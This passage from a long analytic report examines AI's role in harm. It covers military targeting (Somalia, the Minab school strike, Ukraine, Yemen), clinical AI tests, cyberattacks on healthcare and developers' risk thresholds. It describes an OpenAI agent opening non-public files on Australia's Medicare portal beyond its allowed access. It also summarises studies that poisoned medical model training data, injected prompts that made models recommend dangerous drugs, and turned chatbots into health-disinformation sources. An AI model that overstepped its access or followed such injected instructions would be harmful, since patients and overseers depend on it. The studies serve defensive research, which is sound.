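Most of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect the higher rate per strike. That increase is weaker evidence than it looks because the counts are small. If the true share of strikes that harmed civilians had not changed, a gap like the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

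A change in the rules makes the comparison even harder. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules therefore covered all of the later period but only part of the earlier one. Bot Mutiny adds that lower-level officers gained the power to approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more.

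*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) therefore does not blame Maven for the increase. It concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they are also consistent with Maven having saved some lives while looser rules made the campaign deadlier. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know which strikes used AI, which the Pentagon rarely discloses.

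Official casualty figures would not help much. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five. Experts told The Intercept that under the relaxed standards the military may count more of the civilians it kills as combatants. If so, targeting could appear to improve in official records when only the counting method had changed.

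### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Vals AI later used the site in its satellite-image tests. Within two weeks of the strike, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a US military finding that a "targeting error" was to blame. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the US never targets civilians. US Central Command, which ran the operation, declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role.

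The Los Angeles Times published a fuller account in September, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. The US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that it was a war crime.

Counts of the dead vary. Air Force Times cites UN and Iranian officials, and *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, gives a total. The Republican congressman Thomas Massie gave another total when he introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, according to Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*.

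| Source | Date | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Turse and The Philadelphia Inquirer | March 2026 | At least 175 |
| Air Force Times | March 2026 | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| PressTV | July 2026 | 168 |
| Los Angeles Times | September 2026 | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Massie, in Mehr News Agency | November 2026 | At least 156, including 120 pupils |

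Massie's total includes 26 teachers, seven parents who were trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Sources that leave out the technician and the unborn child would reach a lower figure from the same list. According to the Los Angeles Times, even the lowest count makes the incident the deadliest US targeting error for children this century.

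#### How the school stayed on the list

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the military site, and a 2018 image showed a football pitch and playground markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* explains that a US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct the main database.

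NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But a playground was visible in 2018, so images from 2019 should have shown it. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the playground markings, or the school may have been visible and nobody recognised it.

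US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials say this pace left less time for checks. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Mehr News Agency, and never examined the site. At half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take one person 500 hours, or ten people 50 hours each.

#### AI's part

US forces used Maven throughout the campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven combined intelligence into a picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans of attack. His statement is about the campaign as a whole and does not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked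 the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had.

The investigation reportedly found that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect old or conflicting intelligence. It did not detect the error in Minab, but Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data. It later built tools to recheck intelligence and flag reasons to drop a target.

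If the officials are right, the staff were reckless in a way that the automation-bias experiments did not test. Participants in those experiments accepted a machine's advice. In Minab, staff apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that the software had checked the data, which it was not built to do.

Claude's role is less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude was part of the Maven system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, contrary to early coverage, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting the school. Both reports could be true, since a model might rank or describe sites already in a database. Nobody has published a log showing what Claude did with the school site.

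Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejects the focus on AI and attributes the strike to human error and outdated information. It notes that reviewers who did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. This explanation is easier to reconcile with the September account than the headline suggests, because relying on software for a check it doesn't do is also a human error.

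Old data caused such strikes long before AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, and the databases meant to prevent such a mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. A slower campaign against Iran without AI might therefore also have hit the school. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes the more defensible argument that AI can amplify existing failures even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. AI helped staff process many more targets in a day, which made it less likely that anyone would have time to question a mistaken entry.

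The Los Angeles Times, Zee News and NDTV all retell one Bloomberg investigation, so their accounts do not confirm one another. The Pentagon's report could confirm or contradict them. In October 2026, however, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, cited sources who said officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion.

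### Drones under jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI has spread through the strike step because it can steer a small attack drone towards its target after the radio link fails. A pilot normally steers the drone by radio while watching its video. A jammer can drown out the signal, and the link can also fail when the drone drops behind trees or buildings in the last seconds of flight. With machine vision, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. The software then follows the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers towards it without the pilot.

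Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, 100 hits would take 500 to 1,000 manually flown drones but only about 125 to 143 drones with autonomous navigation. The estimate depends heavily on the amount of jamming, and it counts any hit on the object the pilot chose, whether or not that object was a lawful target.

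Such a drone is not a fully autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because a person selects the target. But once the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian walks into view, and the software may lose the marked vehicle and follow another. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike.

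Evidence that drones in Ukraine choose their own targets is much weaker. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. This was a manufacturer's claim about its own product, and Bondar found two years later that full autonomy remained an aspiration. Armies can also overcome jamming without autonomy. Both sides fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control throughout the flight.

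Human control does not guarantee lawful use. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by using drones to hunt civilians in and around Kherson. The pilots could see their victims on video. The danger in those attacks came from the pilots' intent. Greater autonomy would increase it mainly by letting the same number of people carry out more attacks.

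### Two campaigns in Yemen

Comparing two campaigns by the same country might seem a better way to find the effect of AI. Figures that Airwars has reported for US strikes in Yemen give at least 238 civilian deaths in some 339 strikes in 2025. The earlier campaign, which began in January 2024 under President Joe Biden, killed 21 civilians in 931 strikes. Deaths per strike were therefore

238 ÷ 339 ≈ 0.70 in 2025, and 21 ÷ 931 ≈ 0.023 in the earlier campaign.

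The 2025 strikes were about 31 times as deadly for civilians. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a difference, but several other causes can.

One difference is the choice of targets. The earlier strikes concentrated on missile launchers, radars and weapons stores, while the 2025 campaign also hit infrastructure and people in populated areas. Two strikes in April 2025, on the Ras Isa fuel port and a migrant detention centre in Saada, together reportedly killed about 140 people, more than half of the campaign's deaths. Without them, the 2025 rate would fall to about 0.29 deaths per strike, which is 13 times the earlier rate.

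Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, of 884 air operations in those countries. The investigation linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders may accept. Night attacks also caused more casualties, partly because targets are easier to find at home, where relatives are nearby. In the first months of Trump's second term, the operations reviewed killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president in the study.

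There is also no campaign without AI to compare with. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria, according to Airwars. She also told Bloomberg that it had helped locate rocket launchers in Yemen. The military may well have used Maven in 2025 too, but it has not said for which strikes. If both campaigns used it, comparing them cannot show what would have happened without it.

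The campaigns may even count strikes differently. A "strike" can mean one bomb or a raid with many, so a campaign that records hits on 20 launchers as separate strikes will look safer per strike than one that records the same attack as a single strike. The comparison is strong evidence that the 2025 campaign was more dangerous for civilians, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of AI.

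### The case for precision

Supporters of military AI argue that it can reduce civilian deaths. Software can compare new images with old ones, notice people near a target and recommend a smaller weapon. It doesn't get tired, and it can search far more data than a team of analysts. Bot Mutiny reports that a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and lacks only an institutional commitment to doing so.

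The failure in Minab supports part of this argument. A program that compared the target database with recent satellite images, or with the 2019 note, might have saved the school. Palantir's tools meant for this purpose came after the strike, and no public test has measured how many mistaken targets they catch or how many correct ones they wrongly flag. If false alarms are common, staff in a hurry will learn to ignore the warnings.

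Specialists cited in UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* say that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Manson reports that the first Maven models scored below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%. These averages mix easy and hard cases, and the early models are long out of date. A detector that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful if it finds things the analyst missed and someone checks each one, but not if a fast campaign leaves no time for checking.

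Precision can mean hitting the point aimed at, as engineers use the word, or correctly identifying what is there. The missiles in Minab apparently went where their operators sent them, but the target had been misidentified. AI that improves guidance does not prevent that kind of error, and by making strikes easier it may lead commanders to order more of them.

In Somalia, civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% for the later 153 strikes to kill no more civilians than the earlier 64 did. Instead, they rose by about a third. AI could still have prevented some deaths, but any benefit was too small to outweigh the other changes in the campaign. Supporters could reply that some strikes replaced ground battles or heavier bombing that would have killed more people. The number of strikes is not enough to tell whether this happened.

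The claim that AI makes targeting more precise is therefore technically plausible but unproven in war. Armed forces could test it by recording whether software helped select each target and publishing that record with their civilian casualty reviews. A better test would be to give a system to some commands a year before others, with all of them following the same rules. Only the companies and armed forces that make the claim have the data to test it.

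### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer could also try to limit how armed forces use its model. Anthropic has supplied Claude to the US military under a July 2025 contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that existing law had not caught up with what AI can do with data about citizens.

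The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its officials said they had no plans for either of the prohibited uses, but that a private company should not decide how the armed forces carry out lawful operations. They also worried that a supplier with its own limits might object in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that if the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude in these ways, it would give up nothing by agreeing not to.

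The dispute came to a head just before the Iran war:

- In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept them.
- On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Airwars describes the result as a major standoff.
- On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars military contractors from using its products in their defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.
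- On 9 March, after the formal designation, Anthropic sued in two courts.

On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. As of that ruling, Anthropic was still shut out of new Pentagon work but could supply other agencies, and neither court had made a final decision on whether the designation was lawful.

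The US attack on Iran began the day after Trump's order, while Claude was still part of Maven. Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented Claude's use in the attack. Claude reportedly suggested targets and people approved them, which makes it a decision-support system. The limits covered weapons that act without human approval. Under an agreement on Anthropic's terms, the same commanders would still have decided how carefully to check those targets.

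## Tests of clinical AI and the record of attacks on healthcare

Doctors, like military officers, have to decide how carefully to check a machine's output, and researchers can study doctors far more openly. Researchers have tampered with medical models, given chatbots to members of the public, and measured how specialists perform after working with AI. The recorded attacks on healthcare, by contrast, mostly involve criminals who disabled computers or stole data with no known help from AI.

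### Tampering with medical models

An attacker could corrupt a medical model by planting false statements in the text it learns from. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this by replacing one in every 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the public benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical AI, so a hospital could not have detected the problem from those scores.

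Alber and colleagues had more success comparing the models' statements with a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The check's F1 score of 85.7%, which also accounts for false alarms, implies that about one flag in five was false. If harmful statements are rarer in a hospital than in the test, a larger share of the flags would be false, and staff might ignore them.

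An attacker can also tamper with a model already in use by altering its input. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated consultations with three small commercial models, half of them with tampered input. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 tampered consultations (94%) and in 4 of the 108 untampered ones. Some of the advice, such as a dangerous drug combination, could have been lethal. The unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 tampered consultations after the simulated patient had asked about safety.

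Larger models did little better in a follow-up with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Tampering led them to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts. The 95% confidence interval is about 68% to almost 100%, but it applies to a single scenario and to models that their developers have since replaced.

These percentages assume an attacker can already alter the input. They do not account for the difficulty of gaining that access, or the chance that a pharmacist would refuse to dispense the drug. If an attacker had a 5% chance of breaking in and the pharmacist caught nine errors in ten, the 94% would fall to about 0.5% for any given patient.

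### Chatbots that give false health advice on purpose

Someone could also set up a chatbot to mislead patients. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, instructed five leading models to answer health questions falsely in a convincing scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation, including claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Four models complied every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 8 of its 20 answers.

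Consumer products varied more. In November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues sent each of six chatbots 90 requests for health disinformation, 30 direct and 60 indirect (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026).

| Chatbot | Disinformation in response to 30 direct requests | Disinformation in response to 60 indirect requests |
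|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot | 14 | 46 |
| Grok | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI | 14 | 52 |

A test with only direct requests would have ranked Gemini alongside ChatGPT and Claude. Safeguards can also get worse. Copilot refused every direct request in 2023 but met almost half of them in 2025, even though by then it ran on GPT-5, a close relative of the GPT-5.1 model behind ChatGPT. This suggests that refusals depend heavily on the protections a company builds around a model. The clean scores for ChatGPT and Claude therefore apply to the consumer products, and a business that builds its own chatbot on the same models may get different results.

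*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that two DeepSeek models produced nearly all the medical disinformation the researchers requested. It also notes that many Chinese hospitals have built DeepSeek into their clinical work. A model that writes falsehoods on request may still answer a doctor's honest question correctly, so the finding is more relevant to misuse of a hospital's model by an intruder or dishonest employee than to ordinary consultations.

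None of these studies measured whether anyone believed the answers. People spread false cancer cures long before chatbots existed, so the relevant uplift is how many more patients AI would persuade to refuse treatment, which the tests did not estimate.

### Patients who consult chatbots

Even an honest chatbot with good medical knowledge may not help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or their usual method, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

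On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were significantly worse than the control group at naming a condition and no better at deciding what to do. As in the laboratory trial with novices, people using the models did not get the information the models could provide.

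Part of the loss occurred because users left out important information, as they did in their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. More was lost because the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more, but many users left it out of their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

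The chatbots in this trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Most people in both the chatbot and control groups chose the wrong course of action, so a chatbot that is often wrong does not necessarily leave patients worse off.

#### Missed emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department at once. These responses were to only four case descriptions, which covered two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned asthma. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the service made no such error in 128 responses.

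The format of the test greatly affected the results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on the same four emergency cases. With the original wording, which required the model to pick one of four letters, the models understated the urgency in 17% of responses. They did so in 50% of responses when they read a patient-style message and answered in their own words. All the free-text errors were advice to get care the same day, which counted as wrong because the reference answer was to go to the emergency department immediately.

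Another experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect. When asked about an asthma attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could answer freely. These results show that the 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers did not test it.

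ChatGPT Health had a less ambiguous fault in its responses to suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues told it about a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses to the basic description, but in none of the 16 responses to a version that added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger.

More recent models still differ. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Evidence from AI triage tools in actual primary care is more reassuring. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports that such tools understated urgency for between 2% and 17.2% of patients,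 and found no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to them. But the studies were too small to provide much evidence about rare deaths. Even if one study with 877 assessments had followed them all and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 290.

### Doctors who rely on AI

Doctors also follow bad advice, even though they know more than patients. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

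Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the rest. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of doctors in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

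The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A model that is wrong in half of all cases is also much less reliable than a hospital would accept, but tampering would create roughly this situation. A course on the weaknesses of AI did not prevent the damage. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Results may differ in real practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in actual care that looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical model could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

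#### Skills without the machine

Reliance on AI could also weaken the skills that staff need when a system fails. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI marks possible growths on a live video. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced specialists in Poland. In procedures performed without AI, the specialists found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. Seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

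*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss among 13 specialists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The six experienced specialists found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced specialists rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, but the adjusted results showed no significant gain after AI was removed.

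The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian confidence interval for experienced specialists includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Loss of skill is therefore possible but unproven, even for colonoscopy. Nobody has run a comparable test of the skills that matter most when a hospital's computers go down, such as calculating doses by hand.

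### Attacks that stopped care

Two attacks in 2024 show what happens when many healthcare providers lose a shared service. AI played no known part in either.

In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to break into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processes insurance claims and pharmacy payments across the United States. They entered through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity, and obtained data on about 190 million people. UnitedHealth took the systems offline and paid a ransom of $22 million. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. The survey did not count deaths, and hospitals were seeking financial relief at the time, so they had a reason to stress the damage.

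In June 2024 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, hit Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. Staff could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they used more of the blood type that is safe for almost everyone, and the National Health Service had to appeal for donors. A year later King's College Hospital's trust said one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation named a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors.

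Deaths linked to cyberattacks on hospitals are typically hard to attribute. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after ransomware disabled a Düsseldorf hospital and her ambulance had to take her elsewhere. Prosecutors investigated the attack as a possible cause of death but concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

#### Counting deaths statistically

Researchers can get around this problem by comparing large groups of patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) linked a database of US hospital ransomware attacks to the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Because an attack could also change which patients came to hospital, the researchers looked at those already there when it began. Their death rate in hospital rose by more than a third, from roughly 3 in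 100 to 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

That total leaves out younger patients and harm at nearby hospitals. Dameff and colleagues (2023) found that when ransomware disabled a large hospital group in San Diego in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments received about 15% more patients a day. Their stroke alerts rose from 59 to 102 over equal periods. The method can show that attacks kill people, but the numbers are so small that a few more or fewer deaths would change the estimate.

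### AI-assisted extortion

The clearest documented case of criminals using AI against healthcare bodies is in Anthropic's threat report of August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped find vulnerable networks, collect login details and choose which data to take. It also analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote the demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts and shared technical details with other organisations.

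The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data but did not lock the victims' computers, which probably spared patients the kind of disruption seen in London. Exposed medical records can still cause lasting harm. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot check whether any hospital had to delay care.

The report is stronger evidence that AI reduces the labour an attack requires than that it reduces the skill. One person attacked 17 organisations in a short campaign that would ordinarily have taken a team. Change Healthcare's attackers got in with a stolen password and needed no AI to do so. AI may therefore matter mainly by increasing the number of targets attackers can hit. Reports like Anthropic's also miss any gang that runs an open-weight model on its own equipment.

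### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the portal of Medicare, Australia's universal public health insurance scheme. This was a malfunction and does not count as AI misuse, since nobody is known to have directed the agent to do harm there.

The incident is still relevant to misuse, because a barrier that an agent crosses without malicious direction may also fail to stop one that a criminal directs. It shows that an agent can reach restricted parts of a national health system, but not that an agent could have harmed a patient from there. Opening a file is easier than changing one, and an insurance portal does not control drug doses or life support.

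### Insurers and the denial of care

An institution can also misuse a system it is authorized to use. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used its predictions to override doctors and cut off payment for nursing care, although it knew that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

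UnitedHealth denies this. It says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care but does not make coverage decisions, and that doctors make those decisions according to Medicare's rules. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue.

The 90% figure covers only denials that were appealed, so it cannot be used as the software's error rate. At the rates in the complaint, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for all denials, but very sick patients may be unable to appeal even when the denial was wrong.

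In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised its practices. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but a company can also raise refusals by tightening its rules without AI.

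Human approval offers little protection if the person approving a decision doesn't read the file. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a sorting program to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the program was simple and did not use AI, that it applied to routine, low-cost tests, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. If Cigna is right, the case concerns money more than health, but it still shows how quickly approval can become a formality when software prepares the decision.

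### What it would take to cause a catastrophe

None of these events clearly meets California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident with a material contribution from AI. The Change Healthcare attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion, but AI had no known role, and much of the cost came from lost business and recovery, whereas the law counts property damage. Estimated deaths from US ransomware reach about 50 only when added up over several years and many attacks. Insurance denials are spread over many separate decisions. None of these routes could reach the threshold of ten million deaths used in research on global catastrophic risks.

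The mortality estimates suggest roughly how large a single attack would have to be to cause 51 deaths. If ransomware causes one extra death for every 100 patients in hospital, the attack would have to affect about 5,100 patients. An attacker would therefore have to disable about 26 hospitals at once, assuming 200 patients in each. Even with AI, a criminal would struggle to do that one hospital at a time. Attacking a shared supplier of laboratory tests or electronic records would be much easier, and both 2024 attacks spread through a shared supplier.

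The length of the outage also matters. The London hospitals kept treating urgent cases by using manual methods, but far more slowly. These methods are of little use if staff have never practised working without computers, and they would be even less useful if relying on AI eroded staff's manual skills.

Tampering with a clinical model would depend on slow detection, and death statistics are a poor way to detect it. In the earlier example, a corrupted dosing system killed one patient a day in total across 500 hospitals. If those hospitals normally have 1,000 deaths a day between them, they would expect 100,000 over 100 days, with random variation of about 316 either way. The 100 additional deaths would be indistinguishable from that variation, even though they are twice California's threshold.

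Hospitals therefore have to look for errors in the recommendations themselves. Dose limits and checks against established medical knowledge, like the check Alber and colleagues tested, do not depend on the corrupted model. Suppliers can also release an update to a few hospitals first, so that a fault reaches hundreds of patients instead of millions. The most useful protections against ransomware are ordinary ones, such as a second proof of identity at login and backups that an intruder cannot reach. The second proof might have kept the criminals out of Change Healthcare whether or not they had AI.

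Reporting is too weak to show how often AI already contributes to harm. US healthcare organisations must report large data breaches to the government, but those reports count exposed records, not delayed treatments or deaths, so McGlave and colleagues had to build their own database to study mortality. The US system for reporting faults in medical devices was not designed for general-purpose chatbots, and a patient who stays at home on a chatbot's advice may die without any doctor learning of the conversation. The United Nations panel warns that deploying AI without systematic monitoring risks harm where it is hard to detect. The absence of a known mass-casualty event is good evidence that no sudden, visible one has occurred, but much weaker evidence against small increases in deaths spread over many hospitals or homes.

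## Developers' risk findings and expert forecasts

AI developers and forecasters both try to judge these dangers before anyone is hurt. Developers test their own models against capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Forecasters estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Both groups have paid far more attention to biology than to military targeting.

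### How developers set and apply thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by what a model could do for a certain kind of user. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic has two levels, both for weapons that could do catastrophic damage:

- CB-1 covers known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use one.
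- CB-2 covers new types. A model reaches it if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

No single test measures any of these abilities, so the companies combine knowledge questions, red teaming and trials with people. They run many of the tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safety training, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the testing report Anthropic published with the model, describes how the company judges the combined results. In-house specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

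Both companies have applied safeguards even when the evidence was inconclusive. This can make sense even if a developer thinks the danger is unlikely, because leaving out a needed safeguard could do far more harm than adding an unnecessary one. If it would do 100 times as much harm, for example, safeguards are justified whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%.

"We cannot rule out that the model helps novices" is a much weaker claim than "the model has been shown to help novices". Anthropic made the weaker claim about Claude Opus 4 in its *System card* (2025) and released the model with stronger safeguards.

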